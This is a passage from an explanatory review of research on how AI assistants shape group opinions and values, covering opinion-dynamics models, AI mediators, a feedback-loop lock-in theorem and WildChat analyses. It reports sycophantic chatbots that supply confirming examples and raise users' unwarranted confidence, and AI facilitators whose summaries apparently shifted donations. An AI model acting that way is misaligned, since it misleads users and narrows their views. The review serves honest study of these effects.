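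Stubbornness itself may also change. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulate a variant in which people hold on to their original opinion less firmly the further it is from what they hear. This can make a shift permanent even though the original opinions stay fixed. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with a stubbornness of 0.2, which falls to zero once what they hear is 0.2 away from their original opinion. The same AI now moves the whole town to 0.8. The town stays there after the AI is removed, because at that distance nobody gives their original opinion any weight.

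Even this town isn't fully locked in. Its new view lasts, but a second AI with a neutral point of 0.2 would pull it down just as easily. The view would resist change if, for example, people became more stubborn about it or stopped listening to anyone who disagreed. The AI could also reinforce the view by continually adjusting to the town's posts, but in this model it never learns from anyone.

### AI as a mediator

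An AI that mediates between people can also help them find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in the UK, usually of five people, privately wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a simulated election based on those predictions chose which ones the group saw. The members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions.

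Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained participants with a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals. Agreement within the groups, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side, also rose by about eight points. It didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, but those members never talked to each other, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine beats a good discussion. Views converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

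The Habermas Machine builds its statements from the group's own opinions, so its neutral point comes from the group, while an "improve" button's neutral point comes from the AI's training. If ν equals the group's starting average, then B is zero and the formula predicts no shift in the average. The real system is not quite neutral, because minorities made up 29% of the groups on average and had 29% of the weight in the first statements, but 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues see this as protection against a tyranny of the majority.

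They also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Good arguments could produce this pattern, but so could a slanted mediator. The researchers therefore tested whether groups moved further toward a side when the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship, but the estimate was positive (p = 0.15), so some slant remains possible.

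In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) also warns that people can agree on a conclusion without understanding each other's reasons. Members might approve a statement because its wording is acceptable to everyone. Flechtner would instead measure whether people who share more considerations also share more preferences. His data come from groups made up entirely of AI agents, so they don't show how the Habermas Machine would do on this measure. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in their follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, that designers need to build fairness into each part of such a system and then keep monitoring it.

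Other researchers have tried AI that joins a live conversation. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member had some private information. An AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement came too quickly. It raised the share of groups choosing the right candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, although it hadn't been given the answer. But the hiring task had a right answer, and a disagreement about values may not have one.

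An AI could also try to change only the tone of a message. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes a tool that suggests rewordings during a chat between political opponents, such as restating the other person's point before replying. Its designers wanted to help people feel understood, even if they still disagreed, without changing the sender's position. The editing experiments suggest that the rewordings should be checked for changes in position, since models told to preserve meaning often changed it.

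The test closest to a question of values, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gave less encouraging results. It had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide real donations between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though most groups agreed closely without them, which left little room for improvement. But groups with one type of AI facilitator gave 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women than groups with no facilitator, and groups with another type gave 3.8 points less. This analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, so it needs repeating. The transcripts suggest that the AI's summaries often repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more legitimate. Participants still preferred having an AI facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, even though it didn't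 make them contribute more equally to the discussion.

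## Assistants that learn from their users and teach them in turn

Unlike the AI in the editing model, real assistants learn from the people they influence. Developers train new versions partly on what users write and which answers they prefer, and earlier versions have already influenced those users. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop can leave a whole population certain of something false. They support this with a theorem, a simulation in which language models play the users, and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

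### Double counting

Suppose the town wants to know how many hours of help a typical elderly resident needs each week. Carla has looked after one neighbour, who needed 12, and she tells the assistant. It learns from her and later tells her that 12 hours sounds about right. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence and sounds surer the next time she asks, even though the only evidence is still her experience with one neighbour.

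To put numbers on this, count confidence in observations, so that Carla starts with a confidence of 1. The assistant multiplies her confidence by its trust in her, t_A, and she multiplies its confidence by her trust in it, t_U. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies her confidence by g = t_A × t_U, and she adds the result to her one real observation. After m trips, her confidence is

1 + g + g² + … + gᵐ

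| Trips round the loop | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 11 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 51 | 1,281 |

The right answer is 1 in every row. The exaggeration levels off at 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1 and grows faster and faster when g is above 1.

The problem is that Carla and the assistant each treat the other as an independent source, not that they learn from each other. According to Qiu and colleagues, this happens in practice because users see the assistant as an objective third party, while developers treat users' preferences as if the model hadn't influenced them.

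People can become overconfident in a similar way without any retraining. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 105 people used an ordinary GPT chatbot to help them work out a hidden rule about numbers. Their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. The rise was small compared with the differences between people, but it came from examples that fitted what they already believed. The chatbot's effect was indistinguishable from that of one told to supply such examples.

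Economists studied double counting long before chatbots. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) points to earlier work on "persuasion bias", in which people who simply average what they hear count well-connected sources more than once. It also describes information cascades, in which people copy each other and stop contributing what they know privately. Cascades produce confident but fragile agreement, whereas double counting makes agreement harder to break each time the view circulates.

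### The threshold

Now let n residents use the same assistant, without talking to each other. In each round, everyone makes a new observation, and then

a user's confidence = their own observations so far + t_U × the assistant's last confidence

the assistant's confidence = its own observations so far + t_A × the sum of all users' last confidence

Everyone's best guess is an average of their own evidence and what they have heard, weighted by these confidences. A trip round the loop now multiplies confidence by

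g = n × t_A × t_U

Qiu and colleagues prove that if g is at most 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If g is above 1, the probability that they do is zero, because real evidence arrives at a steady rate while the echo grows exponentially and eventually outweighs any new evidence. They ran 15 simulations at each of three values of g. At 0.9 the group's belief converged on the truth, at 1.0 it still tended toward the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 it settled on a wrong value every time.

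With one user, t_A × t_U must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 on each side is enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

The general theorem covers any pattern of trust, including cases where people also listen to each other. Its test is whether the spectral radius of the matrix of all the trusts, meaning the matrix's long-run growth factor per round, is above 1. For a single assistant, that factor is the square root of g, because a view takes one round to reach the assistant and another to come back.

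However, the theorem as printed in the main text can't be right. It is stated for each person's private estimate, which is the average of that person's own observations. The assistant doesn't affect this average, so it converges on the truth whatever g is. The proof in the appendix instead uses the combined belief, which includes what people heard from the assistant, and with that correction the result holds. One line of the proof also makes later evidence lose weight too quickly, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

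An extension allows trust to vary between users and change slowly over time. Lock-in then depends on the sum of t_A × t_U over all users. Suppose the assistant trusts each of 100 residents at 0.1, while half of them trust it at 0.2 and the other half at only 0.02. The sum is 1.1, so lock-in still occurs, even for the sceptics. They count only a fiftieth of the assistant's confidence, but that confidence keeps growing until even this fraction outweighs everything they have seen for themselves.

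### What the group gets stuck with

In the theorem, "false" means only "not exactly true". To see how far off the group would be, we can simplify slightly by assuming that a view completes the whole loop in one round and that the assistant makes no observations of its own.

At g = 1.1, the evidence from the first round ends up with 9.1% of the weight in everyone's final belief. Each later round counts 1/1.1 times as much as the one before, so evidence from the 41st round gets only 0.2%. The town learns about as much as it would by averaging the first 21 rounds equally, and then it effectively stops learning. The typical error of the final belief is

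σ × √((g − 1) / (n(g + 1)))

where σ is the typical error of a single observation. If σ is 2 hours, one user at g = 1.1 ends up wrong by about 26 minutes. A hundred users at the same g end up wrong by less than 3 minutes, because their individual errors mostly cancel before the belief sets. For a question like this, such an error hardly matters.

Lock-in does more damage if the truth changes, or if everybody makes the same mistake early on. Suppose elderly residents need 10 hours of help for the first 20 rounds, and then a new health service cuts this to 4. At g = 1.1, the town's belief settles at 9.1 hours, however many residents see that 4 are now enough. At g = 0.9, it falls to 4.6 hours after 200 rounds and is still approaching 4.

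Unlike most of the earlier models, this one produces a belief that new evidence can't correct, but the belief stays locked in only as long as people keep trusting the assistant. Each user still has a private estimate, based on what they saw for themselves, that the loop hasn't affected. If everyone stopped consulting the assistant at round 200, they would return immediately to these estimates, which average 4.6 hours. If trust fell only enough to lower g from 1.1 to 0.9, the inflated confidence would shrink by a tenth each round, but it would start so large that the town's belief would take nearly 150 rounds to move halfway to that average. Real people probably don't keep a separate record of what they thought before they asked, so they may recover less easily than the model's users.

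### Does a larger group lock in more easily?

The low threshold for large groups depends on the assistant adding up its users' confidence. This is the correct rule for independent witnesses, since a hundred independent observations are worth a hundred times as much as one. If the assistant instead averages the users' confidence, this amounts to dividing its trust in each user by the number of users, n. Then n cancels out of g, and the trust threshold is the same for a large group as for a single user.

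| Users | Trust needed on each side if the assistant adds | Trust needed on each side if it averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5,000 (the town) | 0.014 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

Qiu and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They say the condition doesn't hold automatically for very large groups, because people tend to trust each source less as the group grows. In their example, a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

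It isn't obvious which rule is closer to how developers train real assistants. A model trained on more people learns their views more precisely. But if 60% of them hold a view, training on a million people rather than a thousand shouldn't make the model a thousand times as confident that the view is correct. The model might report the split, or it might give the majority's answer every time. Always giving the majority's answer would have effects closer to those of the adding rule.

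Real conversation also limits how much confidence an assistant can convey. It can say that it is certain, but it can't convey that it is a million times more certain than last year. The model assumes that the assistant can pass on confidence worth billions of observations and that users will weigh it accordingly. If Carla never counts the assistant's answer as worth more than, say, 100 of her own observations, her own evidence will eventually outweigh it and she will arrive at the truth. The loop could still delay her for a long time, but the theorem's permanent lock-in would disappear.

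Even when the assistant adds, a large group just above the threshold takes a while to become overconfident. With 100 users and g = 1.1, users discount each other's evidence so heavily that for the first 38 rounds they are less confident than all the evidence in the town would justify, and they become overconfident only after that. A single user at the same g is overconfident after the second round.

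The model also has the assistant learn from its users every round, much more often than developers retrain real assistants, and it leaves out some forces that might break the loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without imitating people, and say that nobody knows how these forces would interact with the loop.

### When nobody can check the answer

The threshold depends on how much people trust the assistant, and its past errors may lower that trust only if people find out about them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on this. People adjusted their reliance on an AI when they were told the correct answer after each question. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

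Trusting a weak source can harm a group even without a feedback loop. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) simulates groups of 50 people who all see the same AI rating when judging whether a piece of information is credible. Groups that overrate a weak AI do worse than they would with no AI, while groups that underrate a good one only miss out on useful information.

People rarely get such feedback on questions about values, so Carla might keep trusting the assistant however much bad moral advice it gives her. But in the experiments, misplaced trust arose mainly where people lacked a confident understanding of the subject, and many people are quite sure of their values.

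The missing check also raises the question of what the theorem means for values, because it assumes that everyone keeps observing a true quantity. If people's moral intuitions are imperfect observations of a moral truth, the theorem applies as it stands. If they aren't, nobody can end up with a false value, but the arithmetic of double counting still works. Suppose each person starts with a view xᵢ and never receives any new evidence. If g is below 1, they end up at

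(1 − g) × xᵢ + g × (the average of everyone's starting views)

This is the Friedkin-Johnsen model with a stubbornness of 1 − g, in a group where everyone hears everyone equally. If Ana, Ben and Carla start at 1, 2 and 10 and g is 0.5, Ana ends up at 2.7 and Carla at 7.2. When g reaches 1, stubbornness is zero and all three move towards 4.33, as in DeGroot's model. But a DeGroot group that agrees will still shift if an experience changes one member's mind, whereas here the members' confidence keeps growing, so the same experience would have little effect. Double counting above the threshold therefore makes a group's values both less diverse and harder to change.

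People may or may not count their values in this way. Carla may well feel surer of her view when the assistant tells her that most people in the town share it, without realising that it counted her among them. But she might also hold the view for reasons unrelated to how many people agree.

### A simulation with language-model agents

To study opinions expressed in words instead of numbers, Qiu and colleagues assigned opinions on posts from a Reddit debating forum to 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. One post claimed that US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. The others were about population decline, a court ruling on political spending, and whether public discussion had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election.

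In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model. The agents' instructions described the authority as an expert, but it got its opinions from the agents. Each agent then stated an updated opinion in fewer than ten words, and a larger model placed that opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

Opinions on Ginsburg started split, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were near 0.9. The agents ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

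Some of this probably comes from the instructions, which told the agents not to call anything a complex issue and to take an unambiguous stance. That makes it hard to stay in the middle. The published transcripts also show the agents being told how much they trust the authority, in phrases such as "slightly elevated" or "moderately high". One agent first held that Ginsburg's pride had cost her her legacy. The authority replied that staying showed resilience and dedication, and the agent switched sides at once. People rarely switch so quickly. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, a whole conversation with a persuasive AI moved opinions by about 14 points out of 100.

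In the transcripts, the authority also receives five of the group's opinions at a time, although the paper says it receives all of them. Answering from a small sample adds some randomness, and random copying can reduce diversity even if nobody double counts.

The simulation shows that opinions converge, but not that they resist change. The agents never receive evidence about the topics. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that future simulations should test whether agents can still take in new evidence.

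Qiu and colleagues also describe an earlier design that failed. Simulated users asked a tutor about items in a shared knowledge base and then added what they had learned. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the entire knowledge base. The topic was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. But the program kept only the top 100 items and deleted the rest. When the researchers removed that limit, the lock-in disappeared, so they dropped the design. This shows how easily a detail of the software can produce something that looks like lock-in.

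### Can language models stand in for people?

Agents built on the same model may converge for reasons unrelated to an authority or a feedback loop. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tested this by matching every group with a solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. They had 25 agents with different personas discuss four contested topics for ten rounds, using three small open models and three kinds of network.

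On average, the solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions without hearing from anyone. Groups ended up with even less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 runs every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. So interaction reduces diversity among these agents, and it can push them to one side with no authority present. Three sets of instructions designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the loss by about one round.

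Qiu and colleagues report no solo runs, so we can't tell how much of the agents' convergence came from the authority. To find out, researchers could run the same agents alone, with an authority that learns from them, and with an authority whose opinions never change. Only a difference between the last two conditions would be evidence that the feedback loop had an effect.

Getting a realistic range of opinions from one model is also hard. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions from real users and measured how varied the answers were. Giving the model an occupation in one sentence, such as schoolteacher, produced most of the available gain in variety. Adding age, race and location didn't reliably help, and with some models it reduced variety. Asking for diverse perspectives or making the model's output more random had almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues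 partly avoided this problem by starting from opinions people posted on Reddit, but from the first round onwards the same model wrote every new opinion.

Adding real people may change the result. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. Fadel and colleagues say that their own findings concern language models, not people, and the same caution applies to the simulated users of Qiu and colleagues. The simulation shows that a loop like this can produce agreement among copies of one model, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is in a town.

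### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. Their version covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

They then had language models list the concepts that came up in each conversation and arranged 5.4 million of these in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters near the top. A model also picked out the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. To measure diversity, they take two concepts at random from a set of messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. If the tree holds T concepts and that cluster holds C, then

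diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log T

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if every pair shares only the whole tree (C = 10,000), 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of 100, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Because the formula averages T/C before taking the logarithm, a few repeated concepts can greatly lower measured diversity. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, the average of T/C is about 101 and the diversity falls to 0.5. A modest increase in repetition could therefore look like a large loss of diversity. This is a concern because some people used the website to run the same request again and again.

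The measure also counts the subjects people write about rather than their opinions. If half the town wrote to ChatGPT in favour of abortion rights and half against, their messages would score low because they would contain much the same concepts. People who held identical views on a wide range of moral questions would score high. So even a clear fall in this measure wouldn't show that people's values had become more alike.

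**Trends over time.** Qiu and colleagues predicted that diversity would decline as people used the assistant. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but say this wouldn't explain the difference on value-laden concepts.

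**Changes at model updates.** If the feedback loop works through retraining, diversity should start to fall faster when a newly trained version arrives. Qiu and colleagues fitted curves to the diversity data before and after each of three updates and tested whether the slope changed on that date. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change in slope on the date of an update would suggest that the update caused it. They found a downward change in slope for value-laden concepts at all three updates. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, though, only two of their six measures of diversity showed a significant downward change, and one showed an upward one.

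**Individual users.** The overall mix of messages could change simply because different people are using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore also followed the most active 1% of users, comparing the diversity of each person's messages before and after updates while controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two results were significant. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and another showed essentially no effect (p = 0.98). Because the six measures draw on largely the same messages, their agreement on direction is weaker evidence than six separate findings would be.

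Later research makes these individual results important. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months. The users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with a larger version of WildChat and found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and a lot of automated requests. The mix of tasks changed too, with requests to write text rising from 23% to 55% over the period they studied, and this shift could easily produce trends in the concepts people mention.

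People also change how they write to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its opinions. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations and found that users settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, then began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The finding concerns phrasing, and a switch between models instead of an update to one, but it shows that a new model can change what people write simply because it is new.

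Even a clear change in the trend at each update wouldn't show that the model had learned its users' views and was now repeating them, because an update can also change how long the answers are, what the model refuses to discuss and how well it writes code. Qiu and colleagues had no data on what went into each update. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They are bolder in their summary for a general audience, where they describe "noticeable and sustained drops" immediately after new versions came out and don't mention the rise with GPT-3.5-turbo.

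The idea may also have come partly from the same kind of data. In an earlier workshop abstract, Qiu and colleagues wrote that "observations of diversity loss in real-world ChatGPT usage data" had prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the analysis isn't a fully independent test, and testing the idea on new data would be more convincing. Nobody appears to have published a replication on another company's logs.

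Some later work measures entrenchment directly instead of through the variety of concepts. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the principle that a rational person's current belief should not predict how they will change their mind next. If people who lean towards a view reliably become surer of it after thinking it over, they are probably counting something twice. The paper applies this test to the reasoning of language models. Since the test doesn't require a correct answer, researchers could also apply it to people's moral opinions before and after they talk to an assistant.

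An experiment could test the loop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, or that outside researchers use a browser extension to alter its answers. To isolate the effect of retraining, a company could update one version with its users' recent messages and another with equally recent text from people who don't use the assistant. If users of the first version then became more alike in their values, or surer of them, than users of the second, the loop would be the likely cause.

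## One assistant for everyone compared with many different ones

In Qiu and colleagues' feedback loop, a single assistant learns from everybody. Giving each neighbourhood, profession or person a separate assistant could help, depending on what those assistants learn from and whether the group needs one right answer or lasting differences.

### What an AI does to a group's conclusion

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to DeGroot's model of repeated averaging. Everyone starts with one imperfect observation of a true quantity, such as the hours of help an elderly resident needs, and gets no evidence after that. At each step, the AI and the people then update like this:

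AI's next output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × a weighted average of people's current beliefs

a person's next belief = (1 − β) × the average of the beliefs they hear + β × the AI's last output

The weights in the first line are the training weights, which can be unequal, for example because some people write more online. The AI keeps a share ρ of its old output at each step, so a high ρ means slow retraining. The parameter β is how much a person relies on the AI.

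In this model, everyone ends up with the same belief. Since all the first observations are equally reliable, the best belief the group could reach is their simple average. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the belief the group settles on. The AI improves learning if the gap is smaller with it than without it. Nobody grows more confident, so the model has no counterpart to the double-counting threshold. The learning gap measures how wrong the group ends up, not how hard its belief would be to change.

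### Fast and slow retraining

Roughly, the main theorem is that no choice of training weights is safe when retraining is fast. However, a case with two people shows that slow retraining is not always better.

Suppose Ana and Ben give each other's beliefs the same weight as their own, and both rely on the AI at β = 0.2. The training weights are 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. If Ana's first observation is 1 and Ben's is 0, the final belief equals Ana's share of it. The correct share is 0.5.

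After one conversation, Ana and Ben both hold 0.5, and without the AI they would stay there. But the AI's first output is 0.8. At each step from then on, Ana and Ben move 20% of the way toward the AI, and the AI moves a share 1 − ρ of the way toward them, where ρ is the share of its old output that it keeps. If ρ is 0.8, both sides move equally fast and meet at 0.65. If ρ is 0.2, the AI moves four times as far as Ana and Ben do, and they meet at 0.56.

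The slow AI does more damage here because it repeats its badly weighted first output for longer. With training weights of 0.5 each, the group would end at 0.5 at either speed. Slow updating makes the result depend more on the training weights, so it can help only if those weights are good.

Slow retraining also makes a group's views harder to change. Suppose the group has settled, and then an event shifts everyone's view by one point while the AI's output stays the same. By the same arithmetic, the group permanently keeps 0.8 points of the change if ρ = 0.2, but only 0.5 points if ρ = 0.8. A personal assistant undid half of Carla's change of mind after the talk with her mother in the same way, but here it happens to everybody at once. The learning gap doesn't measure this loss, because nobody in the model learns anything new after the start.

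### A majority and a minority

Acemoglu and colleagues state their theorem for a population made up of a majority and a minority, which they call islands. People are h times as likely to be connected to someone on their own island as to someone on the other. A person's influence depends on how many connections they have, and members of the majority have more because there are more people like them to connect with. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and h = 5, the majority has 67% of the people but 76% of the influence on the final belief. As h rises, the majority's share of influence approaches 80%.

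Suitable training weights could let an AI correct this, but its developer won't know exactly how segregated the population is or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for weights that shrink the learning gap across a whole range of cases.

Let π be the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority. Suppose h can lie anywhere in a finite range whose lower end is above 2π and whose upper end is above 20π, and each island's reliance on the AI can take any value between 0 and 1. By the theorem, there is a threshold ρ* strictly between 0 and 1. If ρ is below ρ*, at most one choice of training weights shrinks the gap in every one of these cases. If ρ is above ρ*, the weights that do so form a set of positive measure, so a developer has some room for error.

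In the proof, the threshold ρ* is at least 1/2. For π = 2 and any h between 5 and 41, its formulas give about 0.98, so the AI would have to keep about 98% of its old output at each step. If h is known to be 5, the threshold falls to about 0.69.

The next table shows what goes wrong below the threshold. It uses π = 2, h = 5 and a training weight of 0.62 on the majority, slightly less than the majority's share of the population. Reliance on the AI is 0.2 among those who use it. Each entry is the majority's share in the final belief, which should be 0.667.

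| Who uses the AI | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.2) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Everyone | 0.703 | 0.672 |
| Only the majority | 0.685 | 0.666 |
| Only the minority | 0.773 | 0.754 |

The fast AI makes things worse if only the minority uses it. In conversation, 29% of what minority members hear comes from the majority, compared with 62% of the AI's output. The AI therefore exposes them to more of the majority's view, while the majority hears no more of theirs. The slow AI has the same effect, but it also retains some of its first output, which came from people's original observations, and this is just enough to outweigh the harm.

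The theorem depends heavily on this kind of uneven use. If both islands rely on the AI equally, the paper's formula implies that the final belief always lies between the training weight and the majority's share without AI. Setting the training weight to the majority's share of the population would then help at any retraining speed. The cases that rule out every choice of weights are those in which one island hardly uses the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the developer knows the network and how much each island relies on the AI, some weights always help, however fast the AI is retrained.

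A poorly chosen training weight can widen the gap between the islands, whether it favours the majority or the minority. For π = 2, when both islands rely on the AI equally, any training weight above 0.8 on the majority widens the gap, and more segregation widens it further. Favouring the minority can overshoot. With a training weight of 0.4 on the majority, ρ = 0.5 and reliance of 0.1, the AI opens a gap of 0.04 in a population with no segregation, where there was no gap before. At h = 5 it cuts the gap from 0.09 to 0.01. At h = 50 it widens the gap from 0.13 to 0.16, because the islands hardly communicate by then and the AI has become the main channel between them.

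### Local assistants

To compare one assistant with several, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second topic. Each island has first-hand knowledge of only one topic. A local assistant learns about its topic only from the island that knows it, and that island relies on the assistant more than the other does. A single global assistant uses the same training weights for both topics.

They prove that the local assistants shrink the learning gap on both topics, at any speed of retraining. Replacing them with the global assistant makes learning worse on at least one topic. The table shows an example with π = 2, h = 5 and ρ = 0.5. Everyone's reliance on the global assistant is 0.2. Reliance on a local assistant is 0.2 for people on the informed island and 0.1 for everyone else.

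| Design | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| One global assistant, equal training weights | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Two local assistants | 0.14 | 0.49 |

In this example, the truth on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about a topic start at 0. Others average in that 0 as if it were evidence, so the gap between the final belief and the truth equals the uninformed island's share in that belief. With the global assistant, the two topics' gaps always add up to 1, because any influence it gives one island comes from the other. With the local assistants, the gaps add up to less than 1, so the global assistant must leave a larger gap on at least one topic.

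But the advantage comes from matching sources to topics, not from having two systems. A single model that learned to rely on each island for the subject it knows would do as well as the local assistants. Someone or something must also identify which island is informed about each topic. That is feasible for local health services or jobs, but it's hard to say which island would be informed about what children owe their parents.

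The local assistants don't preserve disagreement either. Both islands still converge on one belief per topic, which is desirable for questions of fact. But if the two neighbourhoods have good reasons to hold different values, a more accurate consensus doesn't help them.

### Shared and personal writing assistants

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) presents a model in which people can remain different, although it concerns writing style rather than values. The model describes a style by how often a writer uses each of a set of linguistic features, such as particular words or sentence structures. Each writer has a fixed preferred style. At each step, the writer moves toward a mix of that style and the assistant's, where the assistant's share, u, is called conformity.

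The table below shows the long-run results when everybody has the same u. The last two columns give the share of the difference between two writers' preferred styles that remains in their writing.

| Assistant | What writers gather around | Left at u = 0.5 | Left at u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | The assistant's original style | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Shared, retrained on users' writing | An average of users' preferred styles | 0.50 | 0.20 |
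| Personal, retrained half on its user's writing and half on everyone's | An average of users' preferred styles | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Personal, retrained only on its user's writing | Nothing shared | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a shared assistant, the share of people's original differences that remains is 1 − u, where u is how strongly they conform to the assistant. With personal assistants, it is (1 − u)/(1 − p·u), where p is the share of each assistant's new training data that its own user wrote. Half-personalized assistants therefore do little to protect differences when people conform strongly. In simulations of 100 invented writers with invented styles and varying conformity, full personalization left about three times as much diversity as no personalization.

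In this table, retraining the shared assistant changes the style people cluster around from the developer's to the group's own, but it doesn't make people any more alike. But when conformity varies, the people who conform least influence the shared style most, because their writing adds the most of their own style to the training data. If two writers have u = 0.9 and u = 0.5, and the assistant learns equally from both, the second writer contributes 83% of its final style.

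These equations are Friedkin and Johnsen's model with the assistant as everyone's only neighbour and stubbornness set to 1 − u. Writers who stopped using the assistant would therefore drift back to their preferred styles, as people do in the editing model once the edits stop.

### The price of monoculture

People may also choose how far to conform. Thejaswi and colleagues study this choice for a shared assistant that never changes. Let L be how much writers care about being close to the common style, which readers find clear. Let P be how much they care about keeping to their own style, and D how much they care about differing from other writers. The best choice for each writer is then

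u = (L − D)/(L − D + P)

or zero if D is larger than L. But when Ana's style differs from Ben's, Ben stands out too, and Ana ignores his gain. If everyone counted the gain to others, D would count twice:

u = (L − 2D)/(L − 2D + P)

or zero if 2D is larger than L. With L = 3 and D = P = 1, each writer chooses a conformity of 2/3, while 1/2 would be best for the group. They keep a third of their distinctiveness instead of half. The price of monoculture is the diversity at the group's best choice divided by the diversity that results when people choose for themselves. Diversity here is the average squared difference, so the price is (1/2 ÷ 1/3)² = 2.25. With L = 2, everyone would still go halfway to the common style, although the group would be best off if nobody conformed at all, and the price is 4.

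The price cannot exceed (1 + D/P)², but that limit is very high if people care much more about standing out (D) than about their own style (P). If D is zero, the price is 1 and conformity is just useful standardization. Refusing to conform doesn't protect a writer, who still loses the contrast with everyone who conforms.

### From language to values

Thejaswi and colleagues analyze only style, not content or reasoning, so applying their analysis to values takes some care. The averaging should extend to values wherever people keep their original values, as the writers keep their preferred styles. The persuasion experiments suggest that people mostly do keep their political opinions.

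The rewards carry over less well to values. People have reasons to conform in their values, since it's easier to get along with neighbours who agree, and a town that agrees can get a care home built. But few people hold a moral view to be different from their neighbours. If D is close to zero for values, the formula gives a price of 1, which means there is no problem.

A better argument is that dissent is useful to other people. A town where a few residents already favour a care home will find it easier to reconsider if half the young people move away. Thejaswi and colleagues consider something similar when they add readers, who benefit from variety but don't choose a style. Writers don't take this benefit into account, so they conform too much even if they don't care about standing out. This seems to fit moral dissent fairly well, because the dissenter bears the burden of disagreeing while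 most of the benefit goes to others, some of whom may not be born yet.

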